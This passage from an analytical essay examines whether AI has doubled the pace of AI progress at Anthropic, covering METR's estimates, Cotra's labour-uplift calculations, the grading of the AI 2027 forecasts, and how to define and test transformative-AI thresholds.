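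More data would help, but it might not settle whether progress has doubled. If new models keep arriving at the same rate, doubling the length of a record cuts the error in its slope by a factor of about 2.8. If most of METR's uncertainty comes from the single year since October 2025, a second year at the same pace would narrow the interval around 1.9 to roughly 1.7 to 2.1, which still includes 2. A modeller who wants a testable threshold of this kind should state in advance how much of the interval has to lie above it.

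### The baseline

The ratio depends on the old rate as much as the new one. dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the earlier rate had been 5 percent lower, the ratio would have been 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

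The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that rate changes greatly if other companies are included. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score from any developer had grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short notes, that this speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's did. Each company sped up only once, so none reached four times its earlier rate. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is the same gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving later.

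Anthropic's present pace is only slightly faster than OpenAI's pace after 2024. If OpenAI's pace counts as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, the threshold is far from being met. This is probably not the intended reading, since a company's policy more naturally refers to its own record. But it matters to an outside forecaster asking whether *AI progress* has doubled, because the pace at the frontier has changed much less than the pace at Anthropic.

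METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thought that much of the initial acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI. They disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. Public scores can't yet be used to settle this, because both explanations predict a line about twice as steep after late 2025. Over a longer period, a single gain from a new training method should leave the line straight, whereas AI that speeds up research more and more should bend it upwards.

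### The index

Anthropic's policy concerns overall capabilities, while the AECI covers tasks that have clear instructions and answers that can be checked by computer or against a marking scheme. Its benchmarks are also close to saturation, with the best models solving most of the tasks. METR was uncertain how these scores relate to wider real-world ability.

An index's scale can create or hide an acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 15 points in one year and by 29 in the next, a ratio of 1.9. If each of those 29 points represents only three quarters as much ability as an earlier point, the ratio of ability gained is about 1.45. Test scores cannot show how much ability a point represents, which is why METR's result changed so much with the assumed distribution of difficulty.

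When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, and it offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to doubt the 1.4 instead.

A large one-off improvement can also look like a faster trend. dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos, a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, followed by a steeper line. After the jump, scores rose 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the steeper line began ten weeks later. dprkay tentatively concludes that progress is now about twice as fast as it was, but was nearer 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

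A jump with no lasting change of pace no longer seems plausible. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could have fit that explanation, but the unreleased models continue the steeper trend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who only have scores for released models may therefore learn of an acceleration several months late.

### Benchmarks compared with companies' own tasks

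OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does real work inside their companies, and the results look far less impressive than those on benchmarks. Naam found a 133-fold gap between OpenAI's internal horizon and that of the best AI from any developer. The corresponding gap for Google was 177-fold, which implies an internal 80 percent horizon of about 9 minutes.

Naam also made a fairer comparison, between the benchmark-based and internal horizons of the same model. The benchmark-based horizon was still 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was larger for the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as the companies'.

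One of the three main objections from Naam's critics was that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into hours. This has some merit, because the conversion extends a relationship fitted to shorter tasks. But Naam was criticizing the practice of making that conversion, and a forecaster who stops making it can no longer use the long horizons it produced.

Another objection was that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Such a lead could account for much of the fourfold difference between the 133-fold and 33-fold gaps, but it can't explain the 33-fold gap, which compares each model with itself.

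The most interesting objection is that employees sometimes ask AI for things nobody could do, whereas benchmark designers normally remove such tasks. If 10 percent of the requests were impossible, AI would have to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, this would shorten the measured horizon by a factor of 2.4. With 15 percent impossible, the factor would be 5.7. Impossible requests could therefore explain a good part of the 33-fold gap, but to explain all of it they would have to make up about 19 percent of requests, which would be surprisingly high.

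A constant gap would not change the growth rate, so it would not affect a threshold of doubled progress. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly between June and October, which suggests that gains on benchmarks carry over only weakly to research. But this record covers only four months at one company, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed about its own work. Naam calls that omission irresponsible for a company that expects to cross such a threshold soon. Without comparable data, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its AECI scores exaggerate progress in the same way.

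### The cause

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 percent of the increase (METR's figure), AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that share, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast if the policy requires AI to account for a full doubling, but only twice as fast if AI just has to be the main cause of a doubling. Cotra's paraphrase, "plausibly attributable", fits the second reading better, and that reading makes the threshold considerably easier to reach.

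Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But the company was already growing during the baseline period, so hiring could explain a faster pace only if the company had since hired faster or found better people.

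In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organisational investment. A company can evidently hand most of its coding to AI without doubling its progress, so the amount of code AI writes is poor evidence that a company has crossed this threshold.

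Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His general remark carries less weight than a measured trend, but the two statements could both be true. In the research equation, steady progress needs ever more research effort as ideas get harder to find, so AI might supply much of that extra effort without making progress any faster. The pace may also have changed between the October report and the interview.

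Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if progress really is faster and AI didn't provide much more research labour, then either another input grew faster or a given amount of research now yields more progress than before. The second possibility would also make self-sustaining acceleration more likely once AI does all the research, because each round of improvement would achieve more.

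### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra calculates in three steps that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, AI must be speeding up the company's researchers much more than twofold, perhaps tenfold.

First, if training computation grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration in effective compute. Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The factor depends on how much of the earlier growth came from algorithms. Kwa puts yearly growth at 2.6-fold for computation and fivefold for algorithmic efficiency. On those figures, algorithms supplied 63 percent of growth on a logarithmic scale, and they would have to improve 2.6 times as fast to double the overall growth rate.

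Next, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally, with the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of each. If the supply of computation is fixed, the labour uplift must be the square of the acceleration in algorithmic progress, so an acceleration of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift would be about 10 after several months, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

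The table applies the first two steps to METR's estimates, using Kwa's growth figures and assuming that AI causes the whole acceleration. The last column shows how much larger the staff would have to be to get the same result by hiring, if doubling the staff raises the pace by 23 percent, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate.

| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Labour uplift needed | Staff needed instead |
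|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.6 times as many |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 19 |
| 2.9 | 4.0 | 16 | 104 |

The last column shows why Cotra describes the uplift as a time warp, in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, rather than as a team ten times as large. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. The square-root assumption also matches Davidson and Houlden's simulation, in which thinking 30 times as fast made progress 5.5 times as fast, almost exactly the square root of 30.

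The step from 4–9 to 10 is the least secure. Suppose algorithms used to become five times as efficient each year and have improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. The uplift needed to sustain that pace has then risen from about 6 to 17 if the returns parameter r is 1.2, but only to about 11 if r is 2. Cotra's figure is therefore quite modest for anyone who thinks that ideas are quickly getting harder to find or that the acceleration began early in the year.

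Cotra notes that the result agrees well with reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls in October, they said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. However, they voted with emoji reactions in the company's chat system, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. When Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that this would mean the company would do equally well without AI if its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author considered this very unlikely.

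More conservative evidence implies a slower pace. Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic merged in the second quarter of 2026 to estimate that AI had raised researchers' output about 2.5-fold. By the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, this would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, which is well short of a doubling and matches METR's estimate with all developers included. The code-based estimate and the staff's figure of 12 could both be roughly right if uplift rose very quickly between spring and October. Otherwise, either the staff are exaggerating or the amount of code understates how much AI helps them.

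Cotra also argues that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious, because the doubling tests only the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computation, not the view that scarce computation will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

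Setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation to 0.7, while keeping them equally important, replaces the square-root rule with a limit of this kind. Algorithms can then never improve more than about five times as fast as before, and overall progress can't exceed about 3.5 times its old rate if computation keeps growing as before. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes a labour uplift of almost 12 instead of 6, even before ideas get harder to find. Taken at face value, the polls would fit this model at least as well as Cotra's.

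## Tests of threshold models and the argument over testability

Nobody can yet compare a predicted crossing date with a real one, because the Superhuman AI Researcher and later milestones have not been reached. Forecasters can check a model's predictions for the years before the crossing. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but by November 2026 progress seemed to be faster than the project's AI Futures Model had predicted.

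### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it makes many predictions with numbers and dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) converted each comparison between prediction and outcome into a pace, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 0.65.

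| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against a central run of the April 2025 model | pace of 1 | pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph published with the scenario | pace of 1 | pace of 0.66 |

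The time horizon has two grades because the published graph contained an error and didn't match the model's runs. The same measurements are slightly ahead of one curve and a third behind the other. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gave 58 to 66 percent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse indicator.

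By August, the AI Futures Project put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise came from new data, but the forecasters had also dropped some old predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been badly wrong. They considered their forecast of public interest in AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. In the scenario, China also merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that.

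In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. These dates assume that the scenario's threshold is correct. If coding automation needs much more capability than the scenario assumes, the predicted date could be wrong even if progress matched the predicted pace exactly.

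*AI 2027* was unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that most had predicted too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

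In the August grading, the measure of how much AI was speeding up software research was far behind most of the others. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of this speed-up for early 2025, so the scenario had started from too high a figure. The speed-up is the graded quantity closest to the model's thresholds, and it produced the surprise three months later.

### The surprise of November 2026

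Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. When the forecasters used their model to reproduce *AI 2027*, the speed-up did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario, after being behind it in August.

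All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

When a speed-up that had a 4 percent chance under a model occurs, how much confidence in the model should fall depends on how likely the speed-up was if the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 80 percent confident in the model and thought that, if it was wrong, there was a 40 percent chance of seeing such a speed-up by November. Seeing it would cut the forecaster's confidence in the model to 29 percent. If the forecaster thinks there is only an even chance that the speed-up is really that large, confidence falls to 58 percent.

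That second calculation is probably closer to the real situation, because nobody observed the 1.7 directly. The figure combines a trend in benchmark scores with METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and outsiders can hardly check the guess.

Tadepalli's alternative explanation is that computation for experiments grew faster. METR didn't rule this out, though it found that faster growth in training computation didn't explain much. If computation for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. If the effects multiply, this leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else. Such growth is plausible, since a company whose researchers are getting more done has good reason to give them more computation.

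Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had said for months, which would mean that part of the surprise came from slow updating.

The direction of past revisions is weak evidence on this. Good forecasts should be as likely to move later as earlier. The group's dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

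### Filtering the simulations

To produce new dates quickly, Lifland and colleagues filtered the model's results without changing the model. They kept only the simulated paths that matched the inferred speed-up in November 2026 and looked at when those paths reached the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. They compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
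|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research uplift per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

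The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In the runs that pass the filter, AI typically already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, a higher level than the straight-line method assumes. The model also lets automation speed up progress further, which most of the simpler methods don't.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates moved later. To see why, suppose AI's contribution, the speed-up minus 1, grows exponentially and has to reach 5. If it went from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 3.3 months and needs nine more months. If it went from 0.1 to 0.7, it doubled every 2.1 months and needs six. The November condition alone keeps both paths, but the May condition removes the steeper one, which had made the median date earlier.

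Filtering is less reliable when the observation is this surprising. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August settings would reach a speed-up of 1.7 in time, so the new forecast comes from the edge of the old distribution, where the forecasters had the least reason to check their assumptions. Filtering also assumes that the equations are right and only the parameters were wrong. If the equations are wrong, it selects runs that match the new data for the wrong reasons.

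The forecasters considered both kinds of error and reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. One of their main candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that has almost reached the Automated Coder level. They also infer that recent ECI points have each added more to research uplift than earlier points did.

Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had listed possible causes in August. The model's figures for computation and staff dated from the previous December, and Halstead already expected more spending on AI than they implied. They also didn't fully allow for rumours of unusually large gains from the first stage of training, which could have put 2026 above the trend.

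In August, Halstead and Lifland had nevertheless moved their dates later to allow for unknown errors. Halstead cut the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. Lifland had made the same kind of adjustment to the previous model and thought it had turned out to be right. This time the new evidence supported earlier dates, so a modeller who wants to allow for unknown errors should probably widen the distribution in both directions instead of shifting it.

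### Why past data provide so few tests

The usual way to test a forecasting model is to run it on earlier years. Kwa thought this was probably not feasible for the simpler model, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Under the model's equations, the uplift is 1.02 if AI does 2 percent of research tasks and 1.05 if it does 5 percent. With a labour exponent of 0.3, these uplifts raise the speed of progress by 0.6 and 1.6 percent, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. At the 37.5 percent share in the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, the effect is about 15 percent.

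Economic data go back much further. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) used them to look for an economic singularity, a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which growth would accelerate sharply. He built a growth model that contains such a boundary, worked out what should happen as an economy approaches it, and concluded that the boundary was not near.

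*Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the tests. As a singularity approaches, for example, capital's share of income should approach 100 percent and productivity growth should accelerate, but productivity growth was slowing. Most of the tests failed outright, and the rest pointed to a singularity more than a century away.

Nordhaus thought the key question was how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. Suppose information earns 5 percent of income and its quantity grows 10 percent a year faster than everything else. In a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution of 2, information's share of income reaches half in about 60 years. With an elasticity of 1.25, it takes about 150 years, and with an elasticity of 1 or less, it never does. A slowly rising share can therefore mean that the singularity is far off, or that substitution has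 so far been difficult and AI could make it easier.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's indicators and adds others, including output growth, labour productivity and real interest rates. Interest rates could rise before growth does, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and will lend only at a higher rate. But interest rates also change for many reasons unrelated to AI, so a rise alone would be hard to interpret. The Lab plans to add one missing indicator through GDP-B, its project to measure benefits that ordinary GDP leaves out.

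Economic indicators are much better at testing models in which growth accelerates gradually than models in which it jumps at a threshold. In GATE, output growth accelerates long before AI can do every task, so Nordhaus's tests would detect the change early. In a threshold model with a sudden jump, growth is normal until AI crosses the threshold, so the tests could all be negative a month earlier. Nordhaus's negative results are therefore good evidence that no gradual economic acceleration was under way when he collected the data, but very weak evidence against a sudden change in the 2030s.

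### One improvement and three curves

Some critics doubt that a capability threshold is defined precisely enough to test. They first argue that the capability index has no natural unit, so rescaling it can turn a steady rise into a plateau or a jump without changing how AI systems rank.

For example, suppose a task has 100 steps, an AI must get every step right, and mistakes are independent. If the AI succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, the probability is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Raising the success rate per step by nine percentage points therefore makes the AI nearly 14,000 times as likely to complete the task. The table shows an AI whose error rate halves every year.

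| Year | Success at each step | Success on the 100-step task | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 8% | 27 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 28% | 55 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 53% | 111 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 73% | 221 |

For the same AI, the second column levels off, the third rises sharply after two years of almost no change, and the last, which resembles METR's time horizon, doubles every year.

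In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from scoring methods that gave no credit for partly correct answers, and that finer scoring showed smooth improvement. Their point applies to any threshold that a modeller places at an apparent jump. But a jump in the measure can matter in practice. A company that needs a whole 100-step task done gets nothing useful from the AI in year 0 and a great deal in year 5.

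Effective compute has the same problem, even though it looks like a physical quantity. As the AI Futures Project points out, software efficiency measures how much less computation is needed to reach the same level of capability, so measuring it requires a capability index. The project's own model converts effective compute into ECI points by convention, making the score a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, with today's score set at 161 and today's growth at 15 points a year.

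Rescaling does not change when the AI reaches a given level of capability. In the example, 99 percent success at each step is equivalent to 37 percent success on the 100-step task and to completing 69 steps half the time, so the AI reaches all three after 3.3 years. The objection is therefore serious for a threshold based on the shape of the curve, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, but much weaker for one based on a level that a modeller can define by particular tasks.

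This defence fails when two indices rank AI systems differently, because neither is then a rescaling of the other. Todd thinks Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, in which progress at the top comes more from mathematics. A company that improved mainly at mathematics could cross a threshold on one index but not the other.

### Uneven ability

Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent time horizon in early 2026 was about 20 times as long on one kind of software task as on METR's tasks. Tasks of this kind need few new ideas, and an AI can easily check the results. The author had expected a gap of about fourfold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20-fold gap means that AI reaches a given time horizon about sixteen months earlier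 on these tasks than on METR's.

Easy checking helps because the AI can write tests, run them and keep correcting its mistakes. The 100-step example assumes that any mistake ruins the task, but this isn't true of mistakes the AI notices and repairs. In Redwood Research's trials, AI did between three and twelve months' worth of useful human work on large software projects. On a difficult AI research task, it did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

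Estimates conflict on how much shorter AI time horizons are on other work than on METR's tasks. Redwood Research thought that horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies were two or three times shorter, while Naam later found 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. A modeller who sets a threshold at "a one-month horizon" without naming the tasks could place it years too early or too late. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder.

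The unevenness of AI abilities is a strong argument against a single index, but a weaker one against thresholds in general. A modeller can state which work the AI has to do to cross a threshold, and can use several indices if different effects depend on different abilities.

### Recognising a crossing

People may also recognise a crossing only after it has happened. Anthropic's progress sped up in about October 2025, and METR published its estimate thirteen months later. Even then, METR and Anthropic could not say for certain whether the models of July 2026 had crossed the company's threshold.

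Some delay in detecting faster growth is unavoidable with noisy data. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and suddenly starts rising by 30. A company finishes a new model every month, and each score differs from the trend by about 4 points. An analyst who knows the old rate exactly still needs about eight months of scores before the estimated new rate is two standard errors above the old one. By then, the index has risen 20 points, which is more than a year's progress at the old rate.

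The delay may grow as AI improves, since Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. There may also be no precise moment to recognise. Mowshowitz accepts that self-improvement will not begin at an exact time, but still finds it useful to speak of a point after which it has clearly begun.

A threshold can still be tested if its crossing is recognised late. Economists usually date recessions months after they start, and the dates are still good enough to test forecasts. Late recognition is a bigger problem for a policy that is meant to take effect at the crossing. A simulation of such a policy should include the delay, because the index will already be well above the threshold by the time anyone responds.

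### Thresholds stated as choices or quantities

A threshold is easier to test when it is defined by a choice that someone could make. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher both depend on such a choice, which is whether a company would rather lose its people or its AI. This kind of definition needs no unit of measurement, and it lets the company weigh the AI's uneven strengths and weaknesses.

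OpenAI has asked its researchers how much of their team's staff or computation they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the staff or 30 percent of the computation. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. If AI made them seven times as fast, a company should be willing to lose up to 98 percent of its researchers to keep AI.

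These figures fit the rule that a company that would give up a share h of its researchers is getting a labour uplift of about 1/√(1 − h). Under this rule, Cotra's estimate of an uplift of 10 for Anthropic implies that the company would give up 99 percent of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such a trade, which is a reason to distrust their reported uplifts. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's question compared a newer AI with an older one, rather than with no AI, so the total uplift should be higher than 1.3.

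The question still has the great advantage that a company can repeat it every few months and watch h rise towards 100 percent. Its weakness is that the choice is hypothetical. No company has to fire its researchers to keep its AI, so staff may have trouble imagining the trade. They may also not want to say that they could be replaced.

Forecasters can also work with a threshold stated as a quantity. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The question is definite enough for people to disagree about, but someone would still have to choose an index of AI progress before scoring the answers.

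The November surprise is evidence that these models can fail a test. The AI Futures Project had given a probability for a specific speed-up by a specific month, and when METR's figures pointed to that speed-up, the forecasters acknowledged that their model had been wrong. Almost any result would have been consistent with a vague claim that AI would soon accelerate research.

### Whether different thresholds are crossed together

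If AI crosses several thresholds within a few months of one another, the choice among them hardly affects the result. The dates in the table of forecasting methods above, which all concern one milestone, span less than a year and a half. Different milestones also fall close together when growth is fast. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, two thresholds whose compute requirements differ by a factor of ten are only eleven months apart. If efficiency gains stopped and only computation kept growing, at 2.6-fold a year, the gap would be almost two and a half years.

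The strength of the argument therefore depends on how good the growth forecast is. People who expect rapid self-improvement can treat the Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that beats experts in every field as nearly the same event, but this doesn't work for Tadepalli and others who doubt that faster AI research will quickly lead from one to the other.

Mowshowitz lists several other things people mean when they ask how long is left, including the first large effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. Even very fast growth in capability would not necessarily bring these close together. Effects on the physical world may be delayed until factories and robots are built, and extinction might never happen. If growth is fast, a simulation can use one crossing time for several measures of AI research ability, but it needs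 separate dates or hazard rates for these other events.

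## How to choose a transformative threshold

The events on Mowshowitz's list lie along a chain in which developers build a more capable AI, companies put it to work, output grows faster, and people's lives change. A threshold can go anywhere on this chain. A later threshold is closer to what most people care about, but the evidence that it has been crossed arrives long after the event, whereas people can observe an early crossing while there is still time to respond.

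### What the candidates measure

The table lists the main candidate thresholds in roughly the reverse order of the chain. The delays are rough judgements of how long after a threshold is crossed someone could be reasonably sure that it had been.

| Threshold | Who could observe the crossing | Probable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | Historians | Decades |
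| A level on a graded scale of impact | Expert panels, and later historians | Years for low levels, decades for high ones |
| World output growing by 30% a year | Statistical offices | About a year |
| AI able to do all tasks or all occupations | Nobody directly, though a panel could vote on it | Probably years |
| AI worth more to a company than its staff | The company's managers | Months, and longer for outsiders |
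| Progress at twice its earlier rate | Anyone with a long record of the company's test scores | About a year |

Karnofsky's definition, a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, is the hardest to use in a simulation. People may not recognise such a change until long after it begins. The name "Industrial Revolution" came into wide use only in the 1880s, about a century after the change began. The definition also doesn't specify a speed. The agricultural revolution took thousands of years, so AI that slowly remade the economy by 2150 would qualify. A simulation could also date the crossing either to when developers finish the AI that sets off the change or to when the change reaches that scale.

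People disagree about whether transformative AI is more or less advanced than AGI. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets a somewhat higher bar for transformative AI than for AGI, because transformative AI must also be useful throughout the economy. It reports that some writers think AGI is already here, although its transformative economic effects are not. In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) call any AI transformative if it could change civilisation profoundly, even if it lacks some human abilities. They follow Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who also divide transformation into levels.

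A graded scale can replace the yes-or-no question of whether AI will be transformative. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated in April and May 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Their estimates give AI a 70 percent chance of matching the Industrial Revolution by 2040 if the Industrial Revolution belongs with electricity, but only 35 percent if it belongs with agriculture. A graded scale makes this ambiguity easier to see, but someone still has to decide which level counts as transformative.

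Economic growth is easier to observe because statistical offices publish the figures. Growth of 30 percent would be obvious within a year. But if growth averages 3 percent and typically varies by 1.5 points from year to year, it takes about three years to be fairly sure that the average has risen to 5 percent. Recovery from a deep recession can also produce a year of fast growth, so it is safer to compare output with its previous peak.

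Growth data may also lag behind AI capability. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates or falls while companies reorganise to use a new technology. A simulation that relies on faster growth to identify transformative AI could therefore show no change, or a slight decline, just after AI has crossed an important capability threshold.

Thresholds of "every task" and "every occupation" are hard to confirm because a single job that people still do better means AI hasn't crossed the threshold, and there could always be one that nobody has checked. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in its forecasts by counting AGI as existing when more than half of a panel agree that it does. The date then depends partly on how quickly the panel's members change their minds, but everyone can find out whether the threshold has been met.

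A company's managers could tell within months whether it had crossed the staff-replacement threshold, but outsiders would have to rely on what the company tells them. Confirming that progress has doubled takes longer, as the thirteen-month delay at Anthropic showed.

### How much the wording matters

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

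An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 survey and two earlier ones, they were more than sixty years apart.

| Survey | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The change of wording made far more difference than a year of rapid progress. That year included the launch of ChatGPT, yet it moved the date for automating every task by only thirteen years. The gap also makes little sense as a difference in capability, because if the capability index grew at 0.5 a year, as in the earlier worked example, automating every occupation would require about 10^15 times as much capability as automating every task.

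Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out some differences between the questions. Before estimating when every occupation would be automated, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That probably made full automation seem more distant. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

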